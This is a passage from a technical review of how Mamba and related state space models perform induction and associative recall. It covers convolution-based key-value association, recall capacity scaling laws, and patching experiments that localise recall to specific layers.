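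Cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers hurt the performance of every model, including GPT-2. But GPT-2 depended on the words that state the relation ("is owned by") in its early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token, while the Mamba models hardly did.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cut only removes information. They leave the result unexplained. It may reflect a real feature of the model, or the cut may push the last layers outside their normal range.

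Window width also affects these results. A nine-layer window covers 37.5 percent of the layers in the smallest models, where cuts did far more damage than in the larger ones. With narrower windows, the small models' results were closer to those of the larger models, and the critical region for the subject stayed in the same place.

Endy and colleagues then divided channels by how slowly their memory fades. Cutting only the slowest-fading third between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as cutting all the channels, while cutting the fastest-fading third had almost no effect. This is expected from the state update, since information has to persist across several tokens to reach the end of the prompt.

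They answer the objection from Sharma and colleagues by saying that the simple cut works, because it reproduces the patterns known from transformers. This shows that the links they cut carry enough information to affect the answer, but it doesn't rule out a leak through the convolution. Their cuts usually cover every token of a subject, so the convolution can leak information only past the subject's end. Induction depends on a single token, so there the leak could invalidate the experiment. If a layer's convolution has carried B forward to B1+1, cutting the link from B1 to A2 may not change the prediction, even in the layer that performs all of the induction. A fair test would cut the links from B1, B1+1, B1+2 and B1+3 to A2 together, and compare the effect with that of cutting four neighbouring links elsewhere in the sequence.

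## How a single Mamba layer can store and look up a token pair

A layer sweep can single out one layer as the source of induction only if one layer can perform induction on its own. A standard transformer needs two layers for this, but a single Mamba layer moves information between positions twice. The short convolution can combine a token with the one before it, which is the association step. The SSM state can then hold the pair until the key reappears, which makes retrieval possible.

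Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, work out how a single Mamba layer can store and retrieve token pairs, prove that such a layer solves a recall task, and look for the same computation in trained models. In the task, multi-query associative recall, the input starts with a list of key-value pairs with distinct keys. The keys then reappear one by one among random filler tokens, and the model must output the matching value at each repeated key. Each query is a case of induction, where the key is A1, the value is B1 and the repeated key is A2.

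### The simplified layer

Koren and colleagues strip the layer down to what the task needs. They remove the gate, the SiLU function, the step size, the normalisation and the residual connection, and they fix the survival rates at 1, so that nothing in the state ever fades. Let wₜ be the vector that stands for the token at position t. The remaining parts work as follows:

1. The input projection copies wₜ into two groups of channels.
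2. The convolution, which here spans only two tokens, delays the first group by one position and leaves the second alone. Its output xₜ therefore holds wₜ₋₁ in the first group and wₜ in the second.
3. The layer takes its key vector from the first group and its query vector from the second, so bₜ = wₜ₋₁ and Cₜ = wₜ.
4. The state adds the product of xₜ and bₜ to what it already holds: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + xₜbₜᵀ.
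5. The readout multiplies the state by the query vector, giving HₜCₜ, and the output projection keeps only the second group.

Hₜ is a table in which each row is the state of one channel. The product xₜbₜᵀ is a table of the same shape, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of xₜ times the j-th number of bₜ.

In the exact version of the construction, each token in a vocabulary of V has a one-hot code, a list of V numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Koren and colleagues prove that the layer then answers every query correctly, provided that the embedding and each channel's state also have V numbers. The proof consists of writing out the sum that the state has accumulated by position t:

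yₜ = the sum, over all positions s up to t, of wₛ × (wₛ₋₁ · wₜ)

The dot product in brackets is 1 if the token before position s is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore includes only tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Since each key in the list has one value, only one term is left, which is the right answer.

### A worked example

Take the sequence "A 2 C 3 A", where A and C are keys and 2 and 3 are their values. (C without a subscript is a token here, and Cₜ is still the query vector.) At each position the layer stores the current token under the one before it:

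| Position | Token | Token before it | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | nothing |
| 2 | 2 | A | 2 under A |
| 3 | C | 2 | C under 2 |
| 4 | 3 | C | 3 under C |
| 5 | A | 3 | A under 3 |

After position 5, the half of the state that the output projection keeps looks like this, with a column for each key and a row for each stored token:

| | A | C | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
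| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last A now acts as the query. Its one-hot code is (1, 0, 0, 0), and multiplying the table by it picks out the first column, whose only 1 is in the row for 2. As a sum, the output is

2 × (A · A) + C × (2 · A) + 3 × (C · A) + A × (3 · A) = 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0

so the layer returns 2.

Only two of the four stored pairs are facts from the list. The layer also writes "C under 2" and "A under 3", because it treats all neighbouring tokens alike. These extra entries take up room in the state but do no harm in this example.

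Without the convolution, the key vector at each position could describe only the current token. In the example, the layer would then store A under A and 2 under 2, and the final query would return A. With the convolution, the layer has the complete pair at B1 and writes it there. Pretrained Mamba writes it one position later, as the layer sweeps below show.

Repeated keys are a problem because their values are stored with equal weight. After "A 2 … A 3 … A", for example, the column for A contains both 2 and 3. Koren and colleagues trained simplified single-layer models to return the *latest* value of a key, but accuracy was about 1/n for a key that had received n values, no better than picking one at random. Two layers solved the problem, since the first can read out the old value and the second can then write the difference between the new value and the old. This weakness matters because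 ordinary text often repeats words, though a full Mamba layer could in principle reduce it by letting older entries fade.

### Fitting the table into a real state

One-hot codes are too large for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table above would have 2.5 billion cells, while the state of one Mamba-130M layer has 24,576 numbers, at the usual 16 per channel.

The solution is to replace the one-hot codes with much shorter, random-looking vectors. Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero, which is the dot product of two different one-hot codes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a linear map can squeeze V vectors of length 1 into a number of dimensions proportional to (log V)/ε² while changing none of their dot products by more than ε. The proof uses a random map. The chance that it badly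 distorts any given pair shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, and there are only about V² pairs. A number of dimensions proportional to log V is therefore enough to bring the chance of *any* bad distortion below 1, so a good map must exist.

Koren and colleagues use the lemma twice. One matrix turns each token into D numbers, where D is the width of the residual stream, and a second reduces these to N numbers for use as key and query vectors. This shrinks the useful half of the state from V × V cells to D × N. They compare the result to a hash table, which converts each key into a short code and stores the value at the position given by that code. Unlike in a hash table, each pair is spread across all the cells, so the stored pairs overlap.

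The overlap limits how many pairs the layer can store. When the query arrives, the matching pair adds about 1 to the score of the right value. Each of the other pairs should add nothing, but its key has a small accidental overlap with the query, typically around 1/√N, and its value has an overlap of around 1/√D with any given candidate answer. The pair therefore adds an error of about 1/√(ND), which may be positive or negative. With F facts in the list, errors of random sign partly cancel and grow only to about √(F/ND). The right value must still beat the largest of V such errors, and the largest of V random errors is about √(2 log V) times the typical one. So recall works when

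1 > √(2 log V) × √(F/ND), which is the same as ND > 2F log V

State size times embedding size must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary. When the number of facts is much larger than N and D, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct answer to a single query as

Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 log V))

where Φ(q) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below q. For 1,000 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, the chance reaches one half when ND is about 13,900, for example with D = 150 and N = 93. Doubling the number of facts doubles the required size. Enlarging the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million also only doubles it.

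No circuit can avoid this growth, because recalling F values from a vocabulary of V requires storing about F log₂ V bits, and a fixed-size state holds a fixed number of bits. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives such a limit for all fixed-state models, whatever rule they use for writing and forgetting. A better rule can only bring a model closer to the limit.

### Evidence from trained models

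A construction shows what weights *could* do, and training may find something else. Koren and colleagues first looked for the parts that the task requires. They trained single-layer models on lists of 16 pairs from a vocabulary of 128, removing one more component each time:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba layer without normalisation | 1.00 |
| State no longer fades | 1.00 |
| Gate also removed | 1.00 |
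| Activation function also removed | 1.00 |
| Convolution also shortened from four tokens to two | 1.00 |
| Convolution removed instead of shortened | 0.06 |

The last figure is close to 1/16, or 0.0625. Without the convolution, the model still recorded which values were in the list but could not match each value to its key, so it guessed among them. Each reduced model was trained separately, so the experiment shows what a layer needs to learn the task, but not whether a complete Mamba layer uses its gate for it.

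In two further tests, Koren and colleagues examined the weights of trained models of the simplified kind. Individual weight matrices are hard to compare with the construction, because rotating one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes the numbers but not the behaviour. They therefore multiplied the matrices together and examined the resulting maps, which such rotations do not affect. One map gives the strength of the match between the two tokens visible at a writing position and the two visible at a reading position. Of its four blocks, only the one that compares the *previous* token at the writing position with the *current* token at the reading position differed clearly from zero, as the construction predicts. The other map, which determines the layer's output, used only the current token at the writing position. Within these blocks, the patterns were more complicated than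 in the hand-built layer.

The raw state looks like noise, with every cell filled. They also decompressed it by projecting both its key side and its value side back to the vocabulary, and the stored pairs then appeared as bright cells in roughly the right places on an almost empty background. This is evidence against a rival design in which each key has its own column of the state, because that design would have required decompressing only the value side.

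The case for this circuit is strong in the simplified layer. For complete Mamba layers, Koren and colleagues have only the indirect evidence that accuracy depends on model size in a similar way. The next section covers what small, complete models learn in training.

### How well the predicted capacity matched

To test the formula, Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of N and D. For simplified layers, accuracy rose from failure to near-perfect recall along the predicted curve, and it depended on N and D in the combination the theory gives. Complete Mamba layers followed a curve of the same shape but did better than predicted. To make the curve fit, the researchers had to adjust one constant by hand to about half its theoretical value. Each point is the best of several training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

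The formula fit less closely at larger scale. With vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and contexts of 1,000 to 4,000, accuracy fell 1.18 to 1.56 times as steeply with vocabulary size as the formula predicts, measured on a scale where the prediction is a straight line. The theory describes how capacity grows well, but gives its exact value only roughly.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found a similar law for close relatives of Mamba. Linear attention, the simplest model in their study, adds value-times-key products to a fixed state, just as the simplified layer does. It retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state at a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 at 32,768. The state needed per pair thus grew by 12.5 percent, close to the 15 percent growth in the logarithm of the vocabulary. Changing the number of parameters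 without changing the state size made little difference.

In their largest test, they trained a single layer, with a state as large as that of one layer in their language models, on 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. Linear attention retrieved 3,018 of the pairs, and DeltaNet, a variant that corrects the value already stored under a key, retrieved 3,442. Limited storage space alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a model would spread the recall of a few pairs over many layers.

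Koren and colleagues extended the simplified model to several layers and found that accuracy depended only on the number of layers times N. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached an accuracy of about 0.38. Concentrating the pairs in one layer therefore gives no advantage in accuracy in this model, and one cannot tell from a recall score whether they are in one layer or several. Dividing a layer's channels into Mamba-2 heads with shared key and query vectors, the default design, does not change the predicted capacity.

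### Counting transitions in Markov chains

Recall tasks have one right answer per key, but in ordinary text a word has many possible successors, and a good prediction reflects how often each has followed it so far. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) studied this statistical form of induction with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last token (order 1) or the last k tokens (order k). Every sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so a model could not learn them in training and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

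For sequences of zeros and ones, the best possible estimate is a simple count. If the current token has appeared n times before, and token j came next on nⱼ of those occasions, then the probability of j is

(nⱼ + 1) / (n + 2)

The added constants give a nonzero probability to a token that has not yet followed the current one. If 1 has followed the current token three times and 0 has followed it once, the estimate for 1 is 4/6.

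A single Mamba-2 layer, followed by a small feed-forward network, learned to match this estimate closely over whole sequences. Two-layer transformers matched it slightly less precisely, and one-layer transformers failed. Bondaschi and colleagues also prove that a simplified layer with a convolution over two tokens can compute the estimate exactly for first-order chains with any number of token types. The mechanism is the table from the worked example, where each transition adds 1 to its cell and the current token selects the column of counts for its successors. This task requires the same mixing of values that spoils recall of the latest one.

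The trained models matched the construction in several ways. The survival rate stayed close to 1 throughout the sequence, which is necessary for early transitions to count as much as late ones. The dot products between the query vector and the key vectors of irrelevant transitions went to zero during training. In a variant where a special token marked a change in the probabilities, the survival rate dropped to 0 at that token, clearing the old counts, and then returned to 1.

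A small example shows why the convolution is necessary. The sequences 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 each contain three 0s and three 1s. If a layer processes one token at a time and its state doesn't fade, it ends both sequences in the same state and must make the same prediction. But 1 was always followed by 0 in the first sequence and by 1 in the second, so the best estimates that another 1 comes next are 1/4 and 3/4. Consistent with this, models needed a convolution over at least k + 1 tokens to learn chains of order k. Without a convolution, a single layer failed even when Bondaschi and colleagues increased its width from 10 to 1,000.

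Two layers without a convolution did succeed, however, so another layer can take over the convolution's role. The same seems to happen in language models. Removing the convolution from a small Mamba-2 model with 14.5 million parameters raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 27.55 to 30.68 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. In a 12-layer model, perplexity rose only from 21.38 to 21.46. Perplexity measures general prediction rather than induction, but these results suggest that a deep network may not need a component that a single layer cannot do without.

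### Long texts and long lists

In Gu and Dao's toy induction test, Mamba's accuracy stayed perfect at more than a million tokens, which they attribute to its ability to remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. This is weak evidence that a fixed state is no real handicap, because the test requires the model to store very little, even though it must store it for a long time. With only 16 different tokens, a complete record of which token last followed each of the others takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits, however long the text is.

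Copying is a much harder test of memory because the model has to keep the whole text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long random text. Once the original has ended, the copy depends only on the state, so a state with M possible settings can produce at most M different copies. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of length L, so a model whose state holds fewer than L log₂ V − 1 bits must get more than half of them wrong. The paper also constructs a two-layer transformer that can copy texts up to a length that grows exponentially with its number of heads. It can do this because its memory grows with the text.

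The proof still allows a state to store strings of ordinary length. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice, Mamba fell well short of this. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 letters, and all the models eventually mastered that length. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

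Another of their experiments helps explain the contrast with the million-token result. The model had to find a short sequence of tokens in a text and output what came next. Mamba did poorly on texts longer than the 30 tokens it had trained on when the sequence came after the text, as in induction. If the sequence came first, it handled longer texts perfectly, because it could check for the match as it read and ignore the rest.

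Pretrained models show the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave them a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had 70 or more entries, a 410-million-parameter transformer beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. The largest Mamba models also copied text poorly even when their states had enough bits to store it, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

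Training appears to account for much of the rest. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four fixed-state language models, none of them Mamba, on ordinary web text. They measured how well each predicted the second token of a rare pair that had already appeared in the same context, which is induction in natural text. Such tokens made up only 1.7 percent of all tokens. The fixed-state models predicted them clearly worse than a comparable transformer did, especially at long distances, but were about equal to it on all other tokens. In the last fifth of training, the researchers then repeated some sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from distant text. Together, these changes closed the long-distance gap to the normally trained transformer with the same architecture, state size and amount of training text, but made general prediction slightly worse.

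## Association and retrieval in small models trained on recall tasks

In Koren and colleagues' hand-built layer, the short convolution performs the association step and the SSM state makes retrieval possible. These functions may be distributed differently in trained models. This is easier to check in small models, because researchers can train hundreds of them from scratch, leave parts out, and patch every layer at every position.

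The main study of this kind is *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, by Aryaman Arora, Neil Rathi and colleagues at Stanford University. According to its second version, from June 2025, Mamba solves recall tasks without induction, but according to the third, from January 2026, it uses induction through its convolutions. Both versions found that a single Mamba layer performs the recall. They differ in where the researchers patched and what they counted as induction.

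### The recall experiment

Arora and colleagues gave each model a list of 32 key-value pairs, then a divider token, then one key from the list, and trained it to output the matching value. In a shortened example, the list is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, the query is C and the answer is 3. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, some for keys and the rest for values. This split makes the task a little easier than induction on random tokens, because a model can tell from a token alone whether it is a key. Guessing among the listed values would be right about 3 percent of the time.

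The researchers trained two-layer models of widths from 16 to 256 on 100,032 such examples, trying a range of learning rates for each. The designs included transformers, Mamba and three other alternatives to standard attention (Based, H3 and Hyena). Based is the most useful for comparison. In these experiments, its first layer is a short convolution and its second is a form of linear attention with a fixed-size state.

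To trace the key, they replaced it in the list with another token and left the query alone, so that the query no longer matched anything. The right answer became much less likely. They then put the clean activation back at one position, between the first layer and the second, and measured what share of the lost probability returned. Since only the key differs between the two inputs, the clean activation can help only at a position that information about the key has reached. That position shows how far the work has got by the end of the first layer:

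| Position where restoring brings the answer back | What the first layer has done | Name of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Key (A1) | Nothing that the answer depends on, so the second layer must do both steps | Direct retrieval in the second layer |
| Value (B1) | It has attached the key to its value, and the second layer must retrieve the value | Two-layer induction |
| Query (A2) | It has already delivered the value to the query | Direct retrieval in the first layer |

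A high score at the query shows that the first layer has already retrieved the correct value, but not how. The layer may have first associated the key with its value, or it may have retrieved the value without that step. Patching between layers cannot distinguish these cases, and the two versions of the study disagree about which one occurs.

The scores also include weak models, because the researchers kept every model in which corrupting the key lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 0.01. When the total effect is close to 0.01, noise can easily obscure the share that a patch restores, so the results from the successful models are more reliable.

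### Two layers for attention, one for Mamba

In transformers and in Based, restoring the value position recovered the right answer, as the standard account of induction heads predicts. In the best Mamba models, restoring the query position recovered it instead. The best attention model gave the right answer a probability of 100 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for the best Based model and 90.3 percent for the best Mamba model. H3 and Hyena also used direct retrieval but failed at the task, so knowing that a model uses direct retrieval does little to predict how well it will do.

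The Mamba model of width 32 was an exception. Restoring the *key* position in this model recovered the answer, which means the first layer contributed nothing essential and the second layer did both steps.

If one Mamba layer does everything, the other should be dispensable, which is easy to test without patching. At width 256, one-layer Mamba models reached 96.25 percent accuracy, compared with 91.25 percent for two-layer models. One-layer attention and Based models both failed. Failure was inevitable for Based because its first layer is only a local convolution and cannot reach back to the list. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) also derives one-layer solutions for Mamba blocks with three different kinds of SSM.

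Three-layer Mamba models usually performed recall in the first layer. Some also used the last layer, but none used the middle one. Layers with the same design can therefore learn different functions, and the architecture does not determine which layer handles recall.

The researchers mistakenly gave every model position embeddings, vectors that encode where each token stands in the sequence, when only the transformer was meant to have them. Without these embeddings, the transformer's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100 percent to 5.62 percent, not much better than guessing among the 32 values. Its previous-token head must identify the preceding token, and attention alone provides little information about order. SSMs, which already process tokens in order, generally did better without position embeddings.

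### What the convolution contributes

Arora and colleagues next retrained Mamba with convolutions spanning four, three, two and one tokens, and with no convolution. Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution, and accuracy jumped when the width went from one to two. Comparing these two widths is cleaner than deleting the convolution, because a convolution of width one is still there but only rescales the current token. The second position adds access to the previous token, which at B1 is the key.

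Wider convolutions also shifted recall towards the first layer. However, a short convolution is not sufficient, since Hyena has one that spans three tokens and still fails. The type of convolution also matters, since replacing the short convolution in Based with a long one, whose weights are generated by a small network, sharply reduced accuracy.

The step from one token to two also stands out in ordinary language modelling. In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) added parts of Mamba-2 one at a time to a plain linear-attention model with about 300 million parameters. A convolution of width two lowered the test loss from 3.13 to 2.93, while widths of three and four lowered it only slightly further, to 2.91 and 2.90. Among the parts they tested, only the gradual fading of the memory could match or beat this gain. Test loss, like perplexity, covers all kinds of prediction, but this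 pattern is what one would expect if the convolution helps mainly by letting the model see the previous token.

An experiment by Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, complicates this picture. They used multi-query associative recall with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution | 99% |
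| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without its gate | 98% |

The attention results fit the account so far. A convolution supplies the association step a single attention layer lacks, and adding it to only the key vectors or only the value vectors worked just as well. But Mamba hardly needed its convolution, which contradicts the finding that Mamba fails without one.

Differences in training may explain the conflict. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates and scored near zero at most others, whereas two-layer transformers succeeded over a wide range. A model that fails without a convolution may therefore be able to solve the task but have been trained at the wrong learning rate. Arora and colleagues covered a thousandfold range of learning rates in the second version of their study, but they trained about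 200 models per experiment across six designs and five widths, which leaves only six or seven rates for each combination. Their task also trains the model on one answer per example instead of many, which gives it less to learn from.

Even if each write to the state depends on a single token, one layer might be able to pair a key with its value because the state fades. Older entries have faded more, so the state keeps some record of when each token arrived as well as which tokens did. The feed-forward network after the layer could in principle use this to match a key to the value that came just after it. Accuracy figures cannot show whether the models of Okpekpe and Orvieto do this. Their result does rule out the strongest claim, that no Mamba layer can perform recall without a convolution. There is still good evidence that Mamba models with a convolution rely on it, and that training without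 one is harder, at least under some conditions.

The latest Mamba drops the separate convolution altogether. In Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, the state update has an extra term for the previous token:

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + βₜ bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + γₜ bₜ xₜ

Here αₜ is the survival rate, and βₜ and γₜ are input-dependent weights. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as a width-two convolution inside the recurrence. They also add learned constants (biases) to the vectors that serve as keys and queries. At 440 million parameters, a model without either change had a perplexity of 16.68. The new term alone lowered it to 16.49, and both changes together lowered it to 15.72. Restoring the old convolution raised it slightly, to 15.85.

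The new term cannot take over the association step as the worked example in the last section requires. It mixes bₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ with bₜxₜ, and each of these products comes from one token. The formula never multiplies the key vector of one token by the content of the next, so "2 under A" never enters the state unless an earlier layer has already combined the two. The biases may help an earlier layer do this. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that they also act like a convolution, because they let a layer store and read recent tokens whatever those tokens are. If so, Mamba-3 may need two layers for induction where Mamba-1 needs one, and findings about the convolution in older models would not apply to it.

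### Patching inside the layer

In the second version of their study, Arora and colleagues traced Mamba's recall to one layer but could not localise it within that layer. Mamba runs a layer's operations as a single optimised GPU routine, and their tools could not access the values inside it. For the third version, they found a way to patch the output of the short convolution before it enters the SSM.

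They again corrupted the key, and this time restored the convolution's output at one position after another. In nine trained models, the answer came back when they restored the position of the next key, B1+1, and in one model when they restored that of the value, B1. If Mamba retrieved values without any earlier association, restoring the key's own position should have brought the answer back. The convolution had moved information about the key forward before anything entered the state.

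The experiment tracks only the key. It shows that the key's identity reaches B1+1 and that the answer depends on it there, but it does not show that the value is also present. However, each write to the state draws on a single position, so the value must also enter at B1+1 to be stored under the key. A four-token convolution makes this possible because at B1+1 it covers the key, the value and the next key. Corrupting the value and repeating the patch would directly test whether the value enters there.

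Most of these models thus write the pair at a different position from the hand-built layer, which writes it at B1. With the default width, the convolution can write the pair at B1, B1+1 or B1+2, because it reaches both tokens from all three positions. With a width of two, it can only do so at B1. The exact position is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether two models use the same mechanism, but it matters greatly for experiments. Someone who patched only B1 in nine of these ten models could wrongly conclude that the convolution plays no part.

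### When key and value are not adjacent

In associative recall, the value always directly follows its key, so a model can solve the task with a fixed shift of one position. Associated words in natural language are rarely arranged so regularly. In "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a reader can connect "John" with "chicken" although the words are not adjacent, and other sentences would put them further apart. Arora and colleagues devised a task called Associative Treecall to test association over varying distances.

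A small random grammar generates each text. Its rules replace a symbol with a short string of others, again and again, until only ordinary tokens remain. Every rule ends in a token that serves as the parent of everything else the rule produced. Suppose a grammar has these three rules:

- S becomes X Y r
- X becomes a p
- Y becomes b c q

Starting from S, the rules yield the text "a p b c q r". The parent of a is p, and the parent of b and c is q. The token r is the parent of p and q, the last tokens of the two phrases inside its rule. A divider and a query token follow the text, and the model must output the query token's parent. If the query token occurs more than once in the text, the query refers to its last occurrence. The correct answer is one place after a, two places after b, and four places after p. In the terms used so far, the child is the key and the parent is the value.

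In the main setting, the grammar has 20 tokens and rules that produce up to five symbols. As before, attention and Based use two-layer induction, while Mamba uses direct retrieval. The second version of the study also included rules that produce up to ten symbols. With these rules, Mamba scored 92.19 percent at width 256, compared with 80.94 percent for attention, even though longer rules put more distance between child and parent.

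High scores on this task call for caution. A two-layer transformer reached 96.25 percent in the main setting, but a one-layer transformer, which fails at ordinary recall, reached 74.69 percent. All texts come from the same grammar, and each kind of phrase favours certain parents, so a model can learn which parents are likely for each child and pick one that occurs in the text. This strategy probably also explains part of Mamba's success, since its convolution reaches back only three tokens and cannot by itself connect a child to a more distant parent.

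To measure how much the models had memorised, the researchers withheld 20 percent of the possible question-answer combinations from training. The transformer of width 256 answered 68.12 percent of these correctly, compared with 95.62 percent of familiar combinations. Mamba relied on memorised combinations more than the other designs, but it also answered many unfamiliar ones correctly. Patching gave similar results on both sets for attention and Mamba, so neither used separate mechanisms for familiar and new combinations. The exception was BaseConv, a design made only of convolutions, or possibly Based (the paper's wording is unclear). It used induction on familiar combinations but much less on new ones.

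Without its convolutions, Mamba could still learn Associative Treecall, though not ordinary recall, and it reached 93.4 percent at width 256. The patching results then matched the pattern seen in attention, with the key's information at the value position after the first layer. The SSM state can carry a token over any distance, so the first layer can bring the child's identity to the parent, and the second can retrieve the parent when the child reappears. Mamba needs both layers once the convolutions are removed, whereas training can otherwise settle on a solution within one layer.

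It is less clear why the same two-layer solution did not emerge on ordinary recall. The architecture does not rule it out, and Bondaschi and colleagues found that two layers without convolutions could learn to count transitions in Markov chains. The larger vocabulary may be the obstacle. Every child and parent appears thousands of times in training with Associative Treecall's 20 tokens, but each key and value appears far less often with ordinary recall's 8,192. The models also made 32 passes through the training data on Associative Treecall and 16 on ordinary recall.

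The convolution's role can therefore differ between trained models. Models of the same design can show the same behaviour but perform the association step in either a convolution or an SSM state, depending on their components and what they are trained on. Larger pretrained models can spread this computation across many more layers, and studies of them, discussed below, differ on how concentrated it is.

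### Does one-layer recall count as induction?

The dispute concerns the mechanism rather than the behaviour. The second version of the study treated induction as a two-layer process that stores the association at the value and retrieves it later. Mamba's mechanism does not fit that definition. The third version defined induction as two stages, which can both happen in one layer: the model first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the value.

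The comparison with Based supports the broader definition of induction. In both Based and Mamba, a short convolution joins the key to its value, and a fixed-size state stores the pair and returns the value at the query. Based has the convolution in one layer and the state in the next, while Mamba has both in the same layer. This difference is the only reason that patching between layers detects the association in Based but not in Mamba. It would be odd to count the same two operations as induction in one model but not the other.

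Experiments can also show that a model does not meet the two-stage definition. Mamba would not have met it if patching the convolution's output had shown that the key's information stays at A1. A convolution-free layer that matched keys to values by their time of arrival might not meet it either, because it would never combine them before the query.

The narrower notion is still useful. A transformer writes the association into the residual stream at B1, where every later layer can use it. In a one-layer Mamba solution, the association exists only inside the layer, and other layers receive only the result at A2. Detecting or changing the stored pair therefore requires intervening within the layer. The convolution also works only over a short, fixed distance, whereas an attention head can associate tokens at varying distances, as the transformers did on Associative Treecall.

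The second version went further and called direct retrieval inefficient, citing the limits that Jelassi and colleagues proved for SSMs. That argument is weak, because the same limits apply to Based, which solved the task almost perfectly with two-layer induction. In the experiments, one-layer Mamba models did slightly better than two-layer ones. Mamba does perform worse than attention, but the number of layers it uses for recall does not explain why.

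## Layer sweeps in pretrained Mamba: layer 17 for induction, layer 39 for names

The recall models in the last section had at most three layers, so recall could happen in only a few places. Pretrained Mamba models have dozens of layers that all learn from ordinary text, and nothing in the design sets one aside for induction. Two studies from 2024 still found a single layer that stood far above the rest. Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M to layer 17 of 24, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced a name-copying task in Mamba-370M to layer 39 of 48. (Both count from 0, so these are the 18th and 40th layers.)

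Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call layer 39 a bottleneck, which is a stronger claim than calling it important. A layer is a bottleneck for a behaviour if nearly all the information needed for the answer has to pass through it between the earlier tokens and the prediction. Removing the layer should then destroy the behaviour, and no other layer should be able to carry the information instead.

### Tracing induction to layer 17

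Wang and colleagues used random sequences of the form [A][B]…[A], with the two As 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart and 128 sequences for each distance. They worked backwards from the prediction in three steps, each time patching a smaller part of what the previous step had identified.

The first step, as described earlier, replaced each layer's SSM state just before A2 with the state from a sequence with a different B. B's logit at A2 changed by these amounts:

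| Distance between the As | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Largest change in any other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 | +0.90 (layer 11) |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 | −0.46 (layer 2) |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 | +1.32 (layer 15) |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 | +0.80 (layer 15) |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 | +0.13 (layer 4) |

Replacing layer 17's state lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2. If the other logits stay the same, the smallest drop divides the odds of B by about 3,300. Replacing layer 20's state lowered B's logit by 0.7 to 2.0, and the largest drop divides the odds by about 7.5.

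A state adds up everything the layer has written since the start of the text, so the second step was to find the position where the write matters. Wang and colleagues patched the input to layer 17's state (the output of the short convolution) at one position at a time. Patching at B1+1 lowered B's logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Patching at B1 changed it by no more than 0.01, and patching at either of the two positions after B1+1 raised or lowered it by at most about 0.5.

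The near-zero effect at B1 is surprising because the convolution can already see both A and B there, and Koren and colleagues' hand-built layer stores the pair at that position. Layer 17 stores it one position later. In "lamp seven violet cord … lamp", it records at "violet" that "seven" followed "lamp".

The third step was to find out which tokens this write depends on. At B1+1, the four-token convolution covers the token before A1, then A1, B1 and B1+1. When the corrupted sequence had a different B, patching the convolution's input at B1 lowered B's logit by 9.1 to 15.2. When it had a different A, patching the input at A1 lowered B's logit by 8.3 to 11.4. Patching the input at B1+1 changed little in either case. The write therefore depends on both A and B, with the key (A) arriving through the convolution's slice for offset −2 and the value (B) through its slice for offset −1.

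Patching inside the layers of the small recall models followed only the key, so it left open whether the convolution performs the association step. In Mamba-130M, patches for the key and for the value both had large effects, which is direct evidence that it does.

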